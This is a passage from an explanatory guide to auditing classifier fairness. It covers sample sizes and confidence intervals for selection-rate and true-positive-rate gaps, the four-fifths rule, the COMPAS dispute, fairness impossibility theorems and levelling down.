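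Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method for small groups, when fewer than 30 people were selected or fewer than 30 were rejected, either in the group or among everyone else. The hiring example with 150 applicants would qualify, because the classifier selects only 20 people from group B. They first treat every selection rate as equally plausible, then update this with the observed counts and draw many pairs of rates from the updated distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences between those pairs. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) proposes a similar approach for the impact ratio.

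### How many people each measure needs

Equal opportunity difference usually needs more data than statistical parity difference because it uses only the people whose true label is positive. If an auditor wants an interval of ±0.05, the groups are the same size, and the rates are those in the hiring example, statistical parity difference requires about 750 applicants in each group. Equal opportunity difference requires about 570 qualified applicants in each group, which means about 1,400 applicants per group if 40% are qualified and about 57,000 if 1% are.

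The smaller group largely determines the precision. In the hiring example, group B's 200 qualified applicants account for 80% of the squared standard error of the equal opportunity difference. Even unlimited applicants from group A would narrow the interval only from ±0.071 to ±0.064.

Real audits often have far less data. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' medical risks, estimates a 73% chance of detecting an error-rate gap of 0.05 with 8,000 patients per group and an 88% chance with 12,000. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest had 30. These estimates are rough, because the same table gives 0.016 as the smallest detectable gap with 8,000 patients, which is hard to reconcile with a 27% chance of missing a gap of 0.05.

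Counting records can also overstate the amount of data. *Same Model, Different People* computes error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives. In its diabetes data, the two groups in one comparison by race have 43 and 31 positives (hospital visits that led to readmission), but these came from only 38 and 24 patients. Two visits by one patient provide less information than visits by two patients, so a formula that treats every visit as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

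Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of all people, an auditor needs a group of at least 35 people, all rejected, to conclude that the group is at a disadvantage. If the classifier treated the group like everyone else, it would still reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time. When half of all people are rejected, a group of ten is enough, provided that at least nine are rejected. A classifier that rejects most people is therefore especially hard to audit for small groups.

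### When one person changes the verdict

The agencies behind the four-fifths rule knew that it was unstable in small groups. In an example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and the rule flags the employer. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants.

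That single change moves the impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.07 and the difference from −0.05 to +0.01. The difference stays within a tolerance of 0.1 both before and after the change because both selection rates are low. Differences are not always more stable than ratios.

One more selection in group B raises the difference by 1/n_B and the ratio by 1/(n_B × p_A). In the EEOC's example, the difference rises by 0.05, which is half of its 0.1 tolerance, and the ratio rises by 0.25, which is more than the whole distance between 0.8 and 1. If group A's selection rate is above one half, the difference is more sensitive relative to its tolerance. Suppose an employer selects 90% of group A and 17 of 20 people in group B. If it selected two fewer people from group B, the difference would go from −0.05 to −0.15 and fail, but the ratio would go from 0.94 to 0.83 and still pass.

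Chance can easily produce such changes. If both groups in the EEOC's example had a true selection rate of 20%, the Black applicants' rate would fall below four-fifths of the white applicants' rate in about a third of samples of that size. It would be more than 0.1 lower than the white applicants' rate in about one sample in seven.

*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* found in simulations that adding a significance test to the rule eliminated many of these false alarms. But the EEOC explains that the agencies chose not to rely mainly on such tests because even a large real difference is unlikely to be significant in a small sample. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several tests and found the same weakness. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant gap therefore avoids some false alarms but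 misses more real disparities than requiring a low ratio alone.

The EEOC's solution is to collect more data. It would not act on the example above alone, but it would treat a lower selection rate that continued over time as adverse impact. An auditor can likewise combine several years of decisions, as long as the classifier and the applicants have not changed much.

### The largest gap among many groups

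With many groups, auditors often report the highest rate minus the lowest. Sampling error biases this difference upwards, because the highest observed rate is usually above that group's true rate and the lowest is usually below its own. The table shows what to expect when every group has 100 members and a true selection rate of 50%.

| Number of groups | Expected largest difference | Typical ratio of lowest to highest rate |
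|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

With five or more groups, a classifier with no true disparity would typically fail both the 0.1 tolerance and the four-fifths rule. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* raised this problem soon after the agencies adopted the rule, and calculated how many applicants per group would be needed to avoid it, for up to ten groups. Even with two groups, subtracting the lower rate from the higher gives a biased estimate, because the result can never be negative. Subtracting group A's rate from group B's avoids this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel on average.

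Lum and colleagues tested six ways of summarising the disparity among many groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance of the groups' rates. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups. Every summary overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. An auditor may therefore find more disparity across 40 languages than across 15 age groups just because the language groups are smaller.

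Their correction applies to the variance, where the bias has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average of each group's squared standard error

For example, if 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 0.8, each group's squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The observed variance will average 0.0032, although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero.

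Analysts commonly use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the corrected variance. They draw many new samples from the audit data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the measure each time. The new samples contain sampling error twice, once from the original data and once from the redrawing. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice as much from each recalculated value as from the original estimate, which they call double correction.

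They tested the intervals on 100 simulated groups, running each setting 1,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of the runs.

| True rates and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
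| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only some of them had a positive true label.

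The corrected variance does not identify which group is worst off, and it is harder to interpret than a gap in percentage points. An auditor who needs the largest gap can simulate how large it would be if all groups had the same rate, as in the table above, and report the simulated gap alongside the observed one. Some auditors avoid the problem by leaving out small groups, which New York's rule allows when calculating the ratio. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how the classifier treats them.

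### Training models on intersecting subgroups

Subgroups become very small when an auditor combines characteristics such as race, sex and age. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), combining four characteristics in the Adult data produced 228 subgroups. These averaged 20 people each in the training data, of whom about 5 had a positive true label. A developer who trains a model to shrink every observed gap between such subgroups will mostly correct for chance, and may make the model less accurate for no benefit.

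The study proposes a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the 95% interval. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. In the hiring example, the excess is 0.11 for the statistical parity difference and 0.03 for the equal opportunity difference. With a tenth as many applicants, both would be zero.

The study also describes SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises the part of each subgroup's gap that chance cannot easily explain, with a small additional penalty on all gaps. On each of five datasets, the researchers looked for the most accurate model that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates. SAFER's model had the lowest prediction error every time, though on the German credit data its lead over the next-best method was within the margin of error.

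Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the researchers judged all the methods by the quantity that SAFER is designed to reduce. A test on the German credit data, where almost none of the gaps were significant, is more informative. SAFER kept the prediction error there at about 0.53, as low as with no fairness penalty. When the researchers removed the allowance for chance, the error rose to 0.69, the same as a model that gives everyone a 50% probability.

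SAFER has a serious weakness with small groups because it does little to reduce a real disparity that affects too few people to be statistically significant. The 95% threshold also becomes less reliable with many subgroups. If all 228 subgroups were treated equally, an auditor who tested each at the 5% level could expect about 11 false alarms. The researchers adjust for this when they count significant gaps, but not when they calculate the average excess.

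### When group membership is missing

A larger sample does not help if the auditor does not know which group each applicant belongs to. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) studies a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census shows how ethnicity varies by occupation, but not how it relates to savings. Many joint distributions of the three characteristics fit both sources, so the researchers calculate the disparity for each one and report the lowest and highest values.

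They tested this in 25,000 simulated cases where they knew the true value. The range always contained that value, but it was usually too wide to be useful. For the difference in selection rates, the average width was 0.57, almost three times the span from −0.1 to 0.1. For the ratio, it was 1.83, even after they discarded cases with ratios above 5.

The researchers also tried the average of all the possible values as an estimate. Its errors averaged close to zero, but individual errors were large, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the difference and 0.41 for the ratio. The method is therefore much less reliable for a single audit than the small average error suggests.

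Ramineni and colleagues explain that small changes in the estimated rates can change a ratio greatly. Suppose the estimated selection rates are 10% for group A and 8% for group B. If group A's true rate is 5%, the difference changes from −0.02 to +0.03, while the ratio doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. The widths of 1.83 and 0.57 do not by themselves show how much worse the ratio is, because the two measures have different scales. But the ratio is unstable when its denominator is small and uncertain.

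The range can still be enough to show whether a model passes the four-fifths rule. In a simplified version of the Adult data, every possible value of the ratio was below 0.8, so the model failed whatever the missing information was. The method has so far handled only three characteristics with two values each, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

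### What to report beside the estimate

An audit report should give the numerator and denominator of every rate so that readers can calculate any of these measures and their intervals. For the equal opportunity difference in the hiring example, the report should state that the classifier selected 480 of 600 qualified applicants in group A and 140 of 200 in group B. Giving only the total of 1,500 applicants would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

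The report should also give the 95% interval, the method used to calculate it, and whether the interval includes zero and whether it includes the tolerance. If the auditor compared several groups, the report should state how many and whether the intervals allow for the number of comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues add that auditors should report every measure they tested, since someone who tries several can otherwise publish only the most favourable.

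Intervals of this kind do not account for missing or wrong data, so the report should state how many people had no recorded group or true label, and how the auditor handled them. If the true labels of rejected applicants are estimates, the interval of ±0.07 around the equal opportunity difference is too narrow, and collecting data on more applicants with the same labelling errors will not correct it.

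## Choosing between equal selection rates and equal true positive rates

More data makes each measure more precise but doesn't make them agree. In the hiring example, the statistical parity difference is −0.16 and the equal opportunity difference is −0.10. Because the groups have different base rates, an employer who closes one of these gaps will usually leave the other open. The auditor then has to decide which gap matters more.

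### Where the gap in selection rates comes from

A group's selection rate is TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b), where b is its base rate. Subtracting group A's selection rate from group B's and rearranging gives

SR_B − SR_A = b_B(TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − b_B)(FPR_B − FPR_A) + (b_B − b_A)(TPR_A − FPR_A)

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal true positive rates | 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.80) | −0.04 |
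| Unequal false positive rates | 0.60 × (0.20 − 0.20) | 0 |
| Unequal base rates | (0.40 − 0.60) × (0.80 − 0.20) | −0.12 |
| Statistical parity difference | | −0.16 |

Three quarters of the gap in selection rates therefore comes from the smaller share of qualified applicants in group B. The exact split depends on which group's rates are used as weights. Using group A's base rate and group B's error rates instead gives −0.06 for the true positive rates and −0.10 for the base rates. Averaging the two versions gives −0.05 for the true positive rates and −0.11 for the base rates, which match Žliobaitė's unexplained and explained differences, respectively.

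### Closing one gap at a time

Suppose the employer improves the classifier so that it selects 160 of group B's 200 qualified applicants instead of 140, and nothing else changes. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds. But it selects 220 of group B's 500 applicants, a selection rate of 0.44. The statistical parity difference is therefore −0.12, and the impact ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

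The employer could instead select 56% of group B, the same share as in group A. That is 280 people, but only 200 people in group B are qualified, so at least 80 of those selected would be unqualified. Group B's false positive rate would then be at least 0.27, compared with 0.20 in group A. Reaching that minimum requires selecting every qualified person in group B, for a true positive rate of 1. If the employer keeps group B's true positive rate at 0.80, the 280 people include 120 who are unqualified, and the false positive rate is 0.40.

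Equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can therefore hold together, but only if the false positive rates differ. Requiring all three to be equal is much harder. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this from the same equation. If both error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is

SR_B − SR_A = (b_B − b_A) × (TPR − FPR)

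If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the difference in their selection rates is zero only if their base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the latter case, the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so a lottery would work just as well.

In the paper's example, a bank preselects mortgage applications. A third of experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers do. The table shows four possible classifiers, with the rate for experienced workers first.

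| Classifier | True positive rates | False positive rates | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Equal error rates | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.43 and 0.34 |
| Equal selection and true positive rates | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.10 and 0.26 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Equal selection and false positive rates | 0.45 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.35 and 0.35 |

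The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether each group's share of the people a profiling algorithm selects matches its share of the population, which is the same as comparing selection rates. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, advise auditors to look for a difference in base rates before relying on that check. Without true labels, selection rates don't show whether the groups' error rates are equal.

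### Equal precision

Some people judge a classifier by whether its precision, the share of selected people who are truly positive, is the same in both groups. In the hiring example, precision is 0.86 for group A and 0.70 for group B.

Equal error rates do not produce equal precision when the share of qualified applicants differs between groups. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so a qualified applicant is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified one. Group A has 1.5 qualified applicants for every unqualified one, and this ratio rises to 6 among those selected. In group B, it rises from 0.67 to 2.7. Precision is therefore 0.86 in group A and 0.73 in group B.

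Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the relationship as a formula:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have the same true and false positive rates. For group B to match group A's precision and its true positive rate of 0.80, the classifier could select only about 27 of group B's 300 unqualified people, a false positive rate of 0.09. Group B's selection rate would then be 0.37, and the gap in selection rates would widen to a statistical parity difference of −0.19.

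A classifier that makes no false positives is an exception. Its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, whatever their base rates, and its true positive rates can also be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions:

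- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict every outcome perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, b. If truly positive people average x and truly negative people average y in both groups, then

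b × x + (1 − b) × y = b

which is the same as (1 − b) × y = b × (1 − x). For two different base rates between 0 and 1, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how anyone produced the scores, so it applies equally to human judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting calibration. If a score of 0.7 means a higher risk in one group than in the other, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently. But equal precision alone does little to protect qualified people. An employer who selected only seven people from group B, six of them qualified, would match group A's precision exactly while rejecting 194 qualified applicants.

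### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with arrests over the following two years, counting a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". A "positive" here is a person who reoffends, so a false positive is someone labelled higher risk who did not reoffend.

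| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those with no new arrest, labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. The figures support both statements. Chouldechova points out that a tool with equal precision must have unequal error rates when the base rates are 51% and 39%. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would have been arrested again, compared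 with 59% of the white defendants given that label. This result shows that some gap in error rates was unavoidable, but it doesn't justify a gap as large as the one COMPAS had.

If the favourable outcome is a low-risk label, the statistical parity difference is −0.24 and the equal opportunity difference is −0.21. In the decomposition, unequal base rates account for only about −0.03 of the gap in selection rates, and unequal error rates account for the rest. But unequal base rates also cause a tool with equal precision to have unequal error rates, so this arithmetic breakdown does not identify the causes of the gap.

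*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also inflated precision but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, as expected from the formulas. Including too many reoffenders raises precision, the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffended, but the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only from people who did.

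### What approximate equality allows

Auditors rarely require exact equality. Suppose the employer selects 160 qualified and 75 unqualified people from group B. The true positive rates are then equal, the false positive rate is 0.05 higher in group B, and the statistical parity difference is −0.09. All three differences are within a tolerance of 0.1, and the impact ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule.

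All three differences can stay within the same tolerance only if the gap in base rates multiplied by group A's TPR − FPR is at most twice that tolerance. In the hiring example, the product is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, which is below the limit of 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit would be 0.10, and no choice of people from group B would bring all three differences within tolerance unless group A's rates also changed.

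Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their proof leaves open how restrictive this is in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that stay within a chosen margin across two groups. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations for base rates up to 10 points apart, and sometimes up to 20. They found more when the base rates were near 50%, so groups at 40% and 50% had more combinations than groups at 10% and 20%.

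They then looked for suitable selections in five real datasets, covering 32 pairings of a prediction task with a characteristic such as sex or race. Only three pairings had no suitable selection of any size. One was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. A task about travel time had a slightly larger difference in base rates, which ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups, but it had suitable selections of up to 55% of people.

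The search decided whom to select using the true labels, which a real classifier does not have. Bell and colleagues therefore show that fair selections exist, but not that a developer can find them. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for finding them by adjusting a trained model's decisions to keep the gaps in selection rates, error rates and precision small at the same time. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced performance only slightly.

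Adding criteria to the audit does not remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair, because two groups can satisfy every criterion on the list and still differ in ways the list does not measure.

### Two tests from 2026

Narla's study of September 2026, the source of the Lending Club figures, tested how well developers can close each gap in practice. It covers eight evaluations based on seven data sources. Narla trained up to three types of model on each, then used Fairlearn to set separate cut-offs for each group, once to equalize selection rates and once to equalize error rates. The table shows the largest gap between groups before and after each adjustment, for gradient boosting models only. The study evaluates the law school data twice, but the table includes it only once.

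| Data and groups | Gap in selection rates | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 0.857 → 0.571 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Census income, by race | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school, by race | 0.351 → 0.030 | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Lending Club, by income | 0.024 → 0.018 | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Agricultural loans, by business type | 0.009 → 0.031 | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Health survey, by race | 0.092 → 0.013 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
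| Mathematics students, by sex | 0.237 → 0.215 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

Of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation, 14 started with a gap above 0.2, and the adjustment for selection rates reduced the gap in 9 of them. Another 4 started with a gap below 0.05, and the adjustment increased it in 3. Tiny groups caused most of the failures. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 combinations with large gaps improved. The remaining one improved when Narla chose its cut-offs on data the model had not seen in training.

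The two measures can make the same model look very different, as the census data show. But the study evaluates each adjustment only by the gap it was meant to close, so someone choosing between them can't tell from it how much equalizing selection rates widens the gap in error rates, or the reverse.

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (April 2026), Alsayed tried to measure such conflicts directly by testing two face recognition models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The data do not record race or sex, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. An index summarised how much accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate disagreed about the groups, with 0 meaning full agreement. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

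Most of this disagreement seems to come from how the index works. It compares accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. In the group results that Alsayed publishes, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on all three measures. The index is about 0.91 for those results, but replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers it to about 0.02. The results are also inconsistent, because a group's overall error rate must lie between its false positive and false negative rates, yet one group has rates of 5% and 3% and an accuracy of 90%, which implies an overall error rate of 10%.

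The study's results at different cut-offs are better evidence of a conflict. As the cut-off rose, the gap in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached one. A strict cut-off accepts few pairs of photographs, so false matches become rare in every group, while missed matches become common and their rates can differ widely between groups.

### The case for equal true positive rates

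Hardt, Price and Srebro's main argument for equal opportunity is that it never penalises a correct decision. A perfect classifier always satisfies it, but violates equal selection rates whenever the base rates differ. In the hiring example, the employer has 760 interviews and 800 qualified applicants, so a perfect classifier could give every interview to someone qualified. Equal selection rates would require 507 interviews for group A and 253 for group B. At least 53 interviews would then go to unqualified people, while at least 93 qualified people in group A would get no interview.

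Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives employers and lenders a better incentive. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment less accurately for group B. Without any constraint, this hurts reliable borrowers in group B, because the bank rejects more of them. If the bank has to approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, it must also accept more defaults from group B, so it can save money by collecting better data about that group.

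A set of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 illustrates equal opportunity, the criterion that groups have equal true positive rates. If lenders used one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default would be much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. The cut-offs that equalize true positive rates lie between that single cut-off and the ones that equalize selection rates.

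The weakest premise is that the labels are correct. Bargh and colleagues consider this realistic for loan repayment, which a bank can observe, but often unrealistic for past human decisions such as hiring. Suppose biased managers recorded 50 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the classifier selects 10 of them. Group B then really has 250 qualified applicants, and the classifier selects 150 of them. Its real true positive rate is 0.60, not the measured 0.70, and the real gap to group A is −0.20, not −0.10. If the employer raises the measured rate to 0.80, the measured gap is zero, but the real rate is 170/250 = 0.68 and the real gap is −0.12.

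COMPAS has a similar problem, because ProPublica counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some white defendants in the "no new arrest" group did reoffend, and the error rates and precision figures would be wrong. Adjusting the data does not reliably fix the problem. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalize base rates appeared to achieve parity. Data from audit studies, which test how employers respond to comparable applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

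A label can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice. If group B had worse schools, fewer of its members may be qualified for the job. The equal opportunity difference then correctly measures how the classifier treats qualified people, but it does not account for why group B has fewer of them.

Even correct labels do not show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical lenders. One improves its predictions by using a person's race, or a close substitute such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only income, which affects repayment directly but differs by race. Group, score and label have the same joint distribution in both cases. No measure based only on those three variables, including the differences in selection rate and true positive rate, can therefore distinguish racial profiling from the use of income.

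### The case for equal selection rates

The statistical parity difference does not use labels, so biased labels cannot distort it. This is especially useful when an auditor believes that the groups are equally qualified and that the records are wrong. With equal base rates, the gap in selection rates is a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so if selection rates differ, at least one of those rates must differ too, even though the auditor cannot calculate either.

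An employer or university may also want equal selection rates when the difference in qualifications is real, to share opportunities in proportion to the population or to stop past exclusion from determining who gets the next opportunity. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

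The weakest premise in the case for equal selection rates is that a recorded difference between the groups should not affect the result. If the difference is real, ignoring it can harm the people the criterion is meant to help. A bank that approves more loans in group B to equalize selection rates may lend to people who then default and damage their credit. In medicine, treating equal shares of two groups would be a mistake if a disease were twice as common in one of them. Another objection, from Hardt and colleagues, is that the criterion lets an employer choose unqualified people from one group.

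### What to settle before choosing

The choice depends mainly on how people obtained the labels and on what happens to those whom the classifier gets wrong.

| Situation | Comparison to put first |
|---|---|
| Reliable labels, and the main harm is rejecting qualified people | True positive rates |
| Reliable labels, and both kinds of error cause serious harm | True and false positive rates, reported separately |
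| Missing labels, or labels that repeat past discrimination | Selection rates, with outside evidence about base rates |
| A judge or doctor will use the result as an estimate of risk | Precision or calibration, together with the error rates |

To judge the labels, an auditor should find out who recorded them and whether they describe an event, such as a missed payment, or someone's opinion, such as a manager's rating. If mistakes are likely, the auditor can recalculate the equal opportunity difference under several assumptions about how many people have the wrong label. In the example above, 50 wrong labels out of 500 doubled the gap.

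The auditor should then work out which error harms whom. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives defendants labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With the COMPAS false positive rates and a 12-month difference between the penalties, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who would not.

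The same error rates would have the opposite meaning if a high-risk label brought help, such as a place on a support programme. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS labelled 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk. It would therefore miss a larger share of the white defendants who needed help.

Equal error rates also do not guarantee equal benefit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that equalized odds is equivalent to equal average benefit for people with the same true label only under certain conditions. One condition is that a given decision is worth the same to people in both groups. Being refused a loan may do more harm to people in a group with less savings, so equal true positive rates could still leave them worse off.

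Finally, the auditor should compare the number of places with the number of qualified people. The two rules conflict severely when the employer wants to select 56% of a group in which only 40% are qualified, but much less when the employer has only 30 interviews to offer. If the classifier can identify 30 qualified people, equal true positive rates would give group A 22 or 23 interviews and group B 7 or 8, while equal selection rates would give them 20 and 10. Neither rule requires the employer to interview anyone unqualified, so the choice affects only how 30 interviews are shared among 800 qualified people.

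## What a single gap between groups can hide

A statistical parity difference of zero means that a classifier selects the same share of each group. It does not show how large that share is, which members of each group are selected, or whether a gap would appear at another cut-off. An impact ratio of 1 leaves out the same information, so an auditor using either measure has to report more than the gap.

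### Equality by making one group worse off

The employer in the hiring example can close the gap in selection rates in at least three ways.

| Change | Group A selected | Group B selected | Total interviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 (0.56) | 200 (0.40) | 760 | −0.16 |
| Cut group A's interviews | 400 (0.40) | 200 (0.40) | 600 | 0 |
| Move 53 interviews to group B | 507 (0.51) | 253 (0.51) | 760 | 0 |
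| Add interviews for group B | 560 (0.56) | 280 (0.56) | 840 | 0 |

The first change takes interviews away from 160 people and gives none to anyone else, yet it scores as well as the other two. The employer could also close the equal opportunity difference by rejecting another 60 qualified people in group A.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and use it as an objection to egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell raised the objection against fair machine learning in 2023. As Goethals and colleagues summarise the argument, methods that enforce equality often reduce harm in one group while increasing it in another. For example, if a developer equalises true positive rates in cancer screening, the test will often miss more cancers in some groups than before. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell found that researchers were not doing the measurement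 or analysis needed to justify such losses.

The worse model can look fairer by both difference and ratio. In an example from *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023), one model has true positive rates of 0.50 for its worst-off group and 0.60 for its best-off group, while another has 0.65 and 0.95. The second model is better for both groups, but the first has a smaller difference (0.10 against 0.30) and a ratio closer to 1 (0.83 against 0.68). Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. When an audit covers many combinations of characteristics, most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so lower accuracy in those two groups hardly changes the overall figure.

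Losses for the privileged group are common in practice. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested existing methods for reducing bias on a range of tasks. Depending on the method, the privileged group's selection rate fell by a statistically large amount in 31% to 63% of tasks, and its true positive rate fell by a statistically large amount in 25% to 63%. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose by a large amount in 38% to 84% of tasks, so many of these changes probably moved opportunities between groups instead of eliminating them.

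*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) looked for cases in which a reported gain in fairness concealed a decline in performance. The rate of such cases was 69.9% over all methods, but it was 55.0% even for pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points. Almost all of the excess over 55.0% came from one method, which sets separate cut-offs for each group to equalize both error rates. That method can only use a pair of true and false positive rates that is achievable in every group. If the model predicts less accurately for one group, the method has to make its predictions for the other groups less accurate to match.

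A legal settlement over Meta's advertising had the same weakness. Meta agreed to distribute ads for opportunities such as housing more evenly across groups, and built a system to do it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's metrics did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

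Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose an alternative, "levelling up", which replaces equality with a minimum rate for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a toolkit for building fair classifiers, lets a developer require a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in each group, or combine a limit on the gap with a rule against levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a baseline that no group may fall below. If the baselines in the hiring example were the current selection rates of 0.56 and 0.40, the employer could equalize the rates only by adding interviews.

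Setting only a minimum rate for each group can leave a large gap between them. The hiring example already meets a minimum true positive rate of 0.7, but qualified people in group B are still less likely to get an interview.

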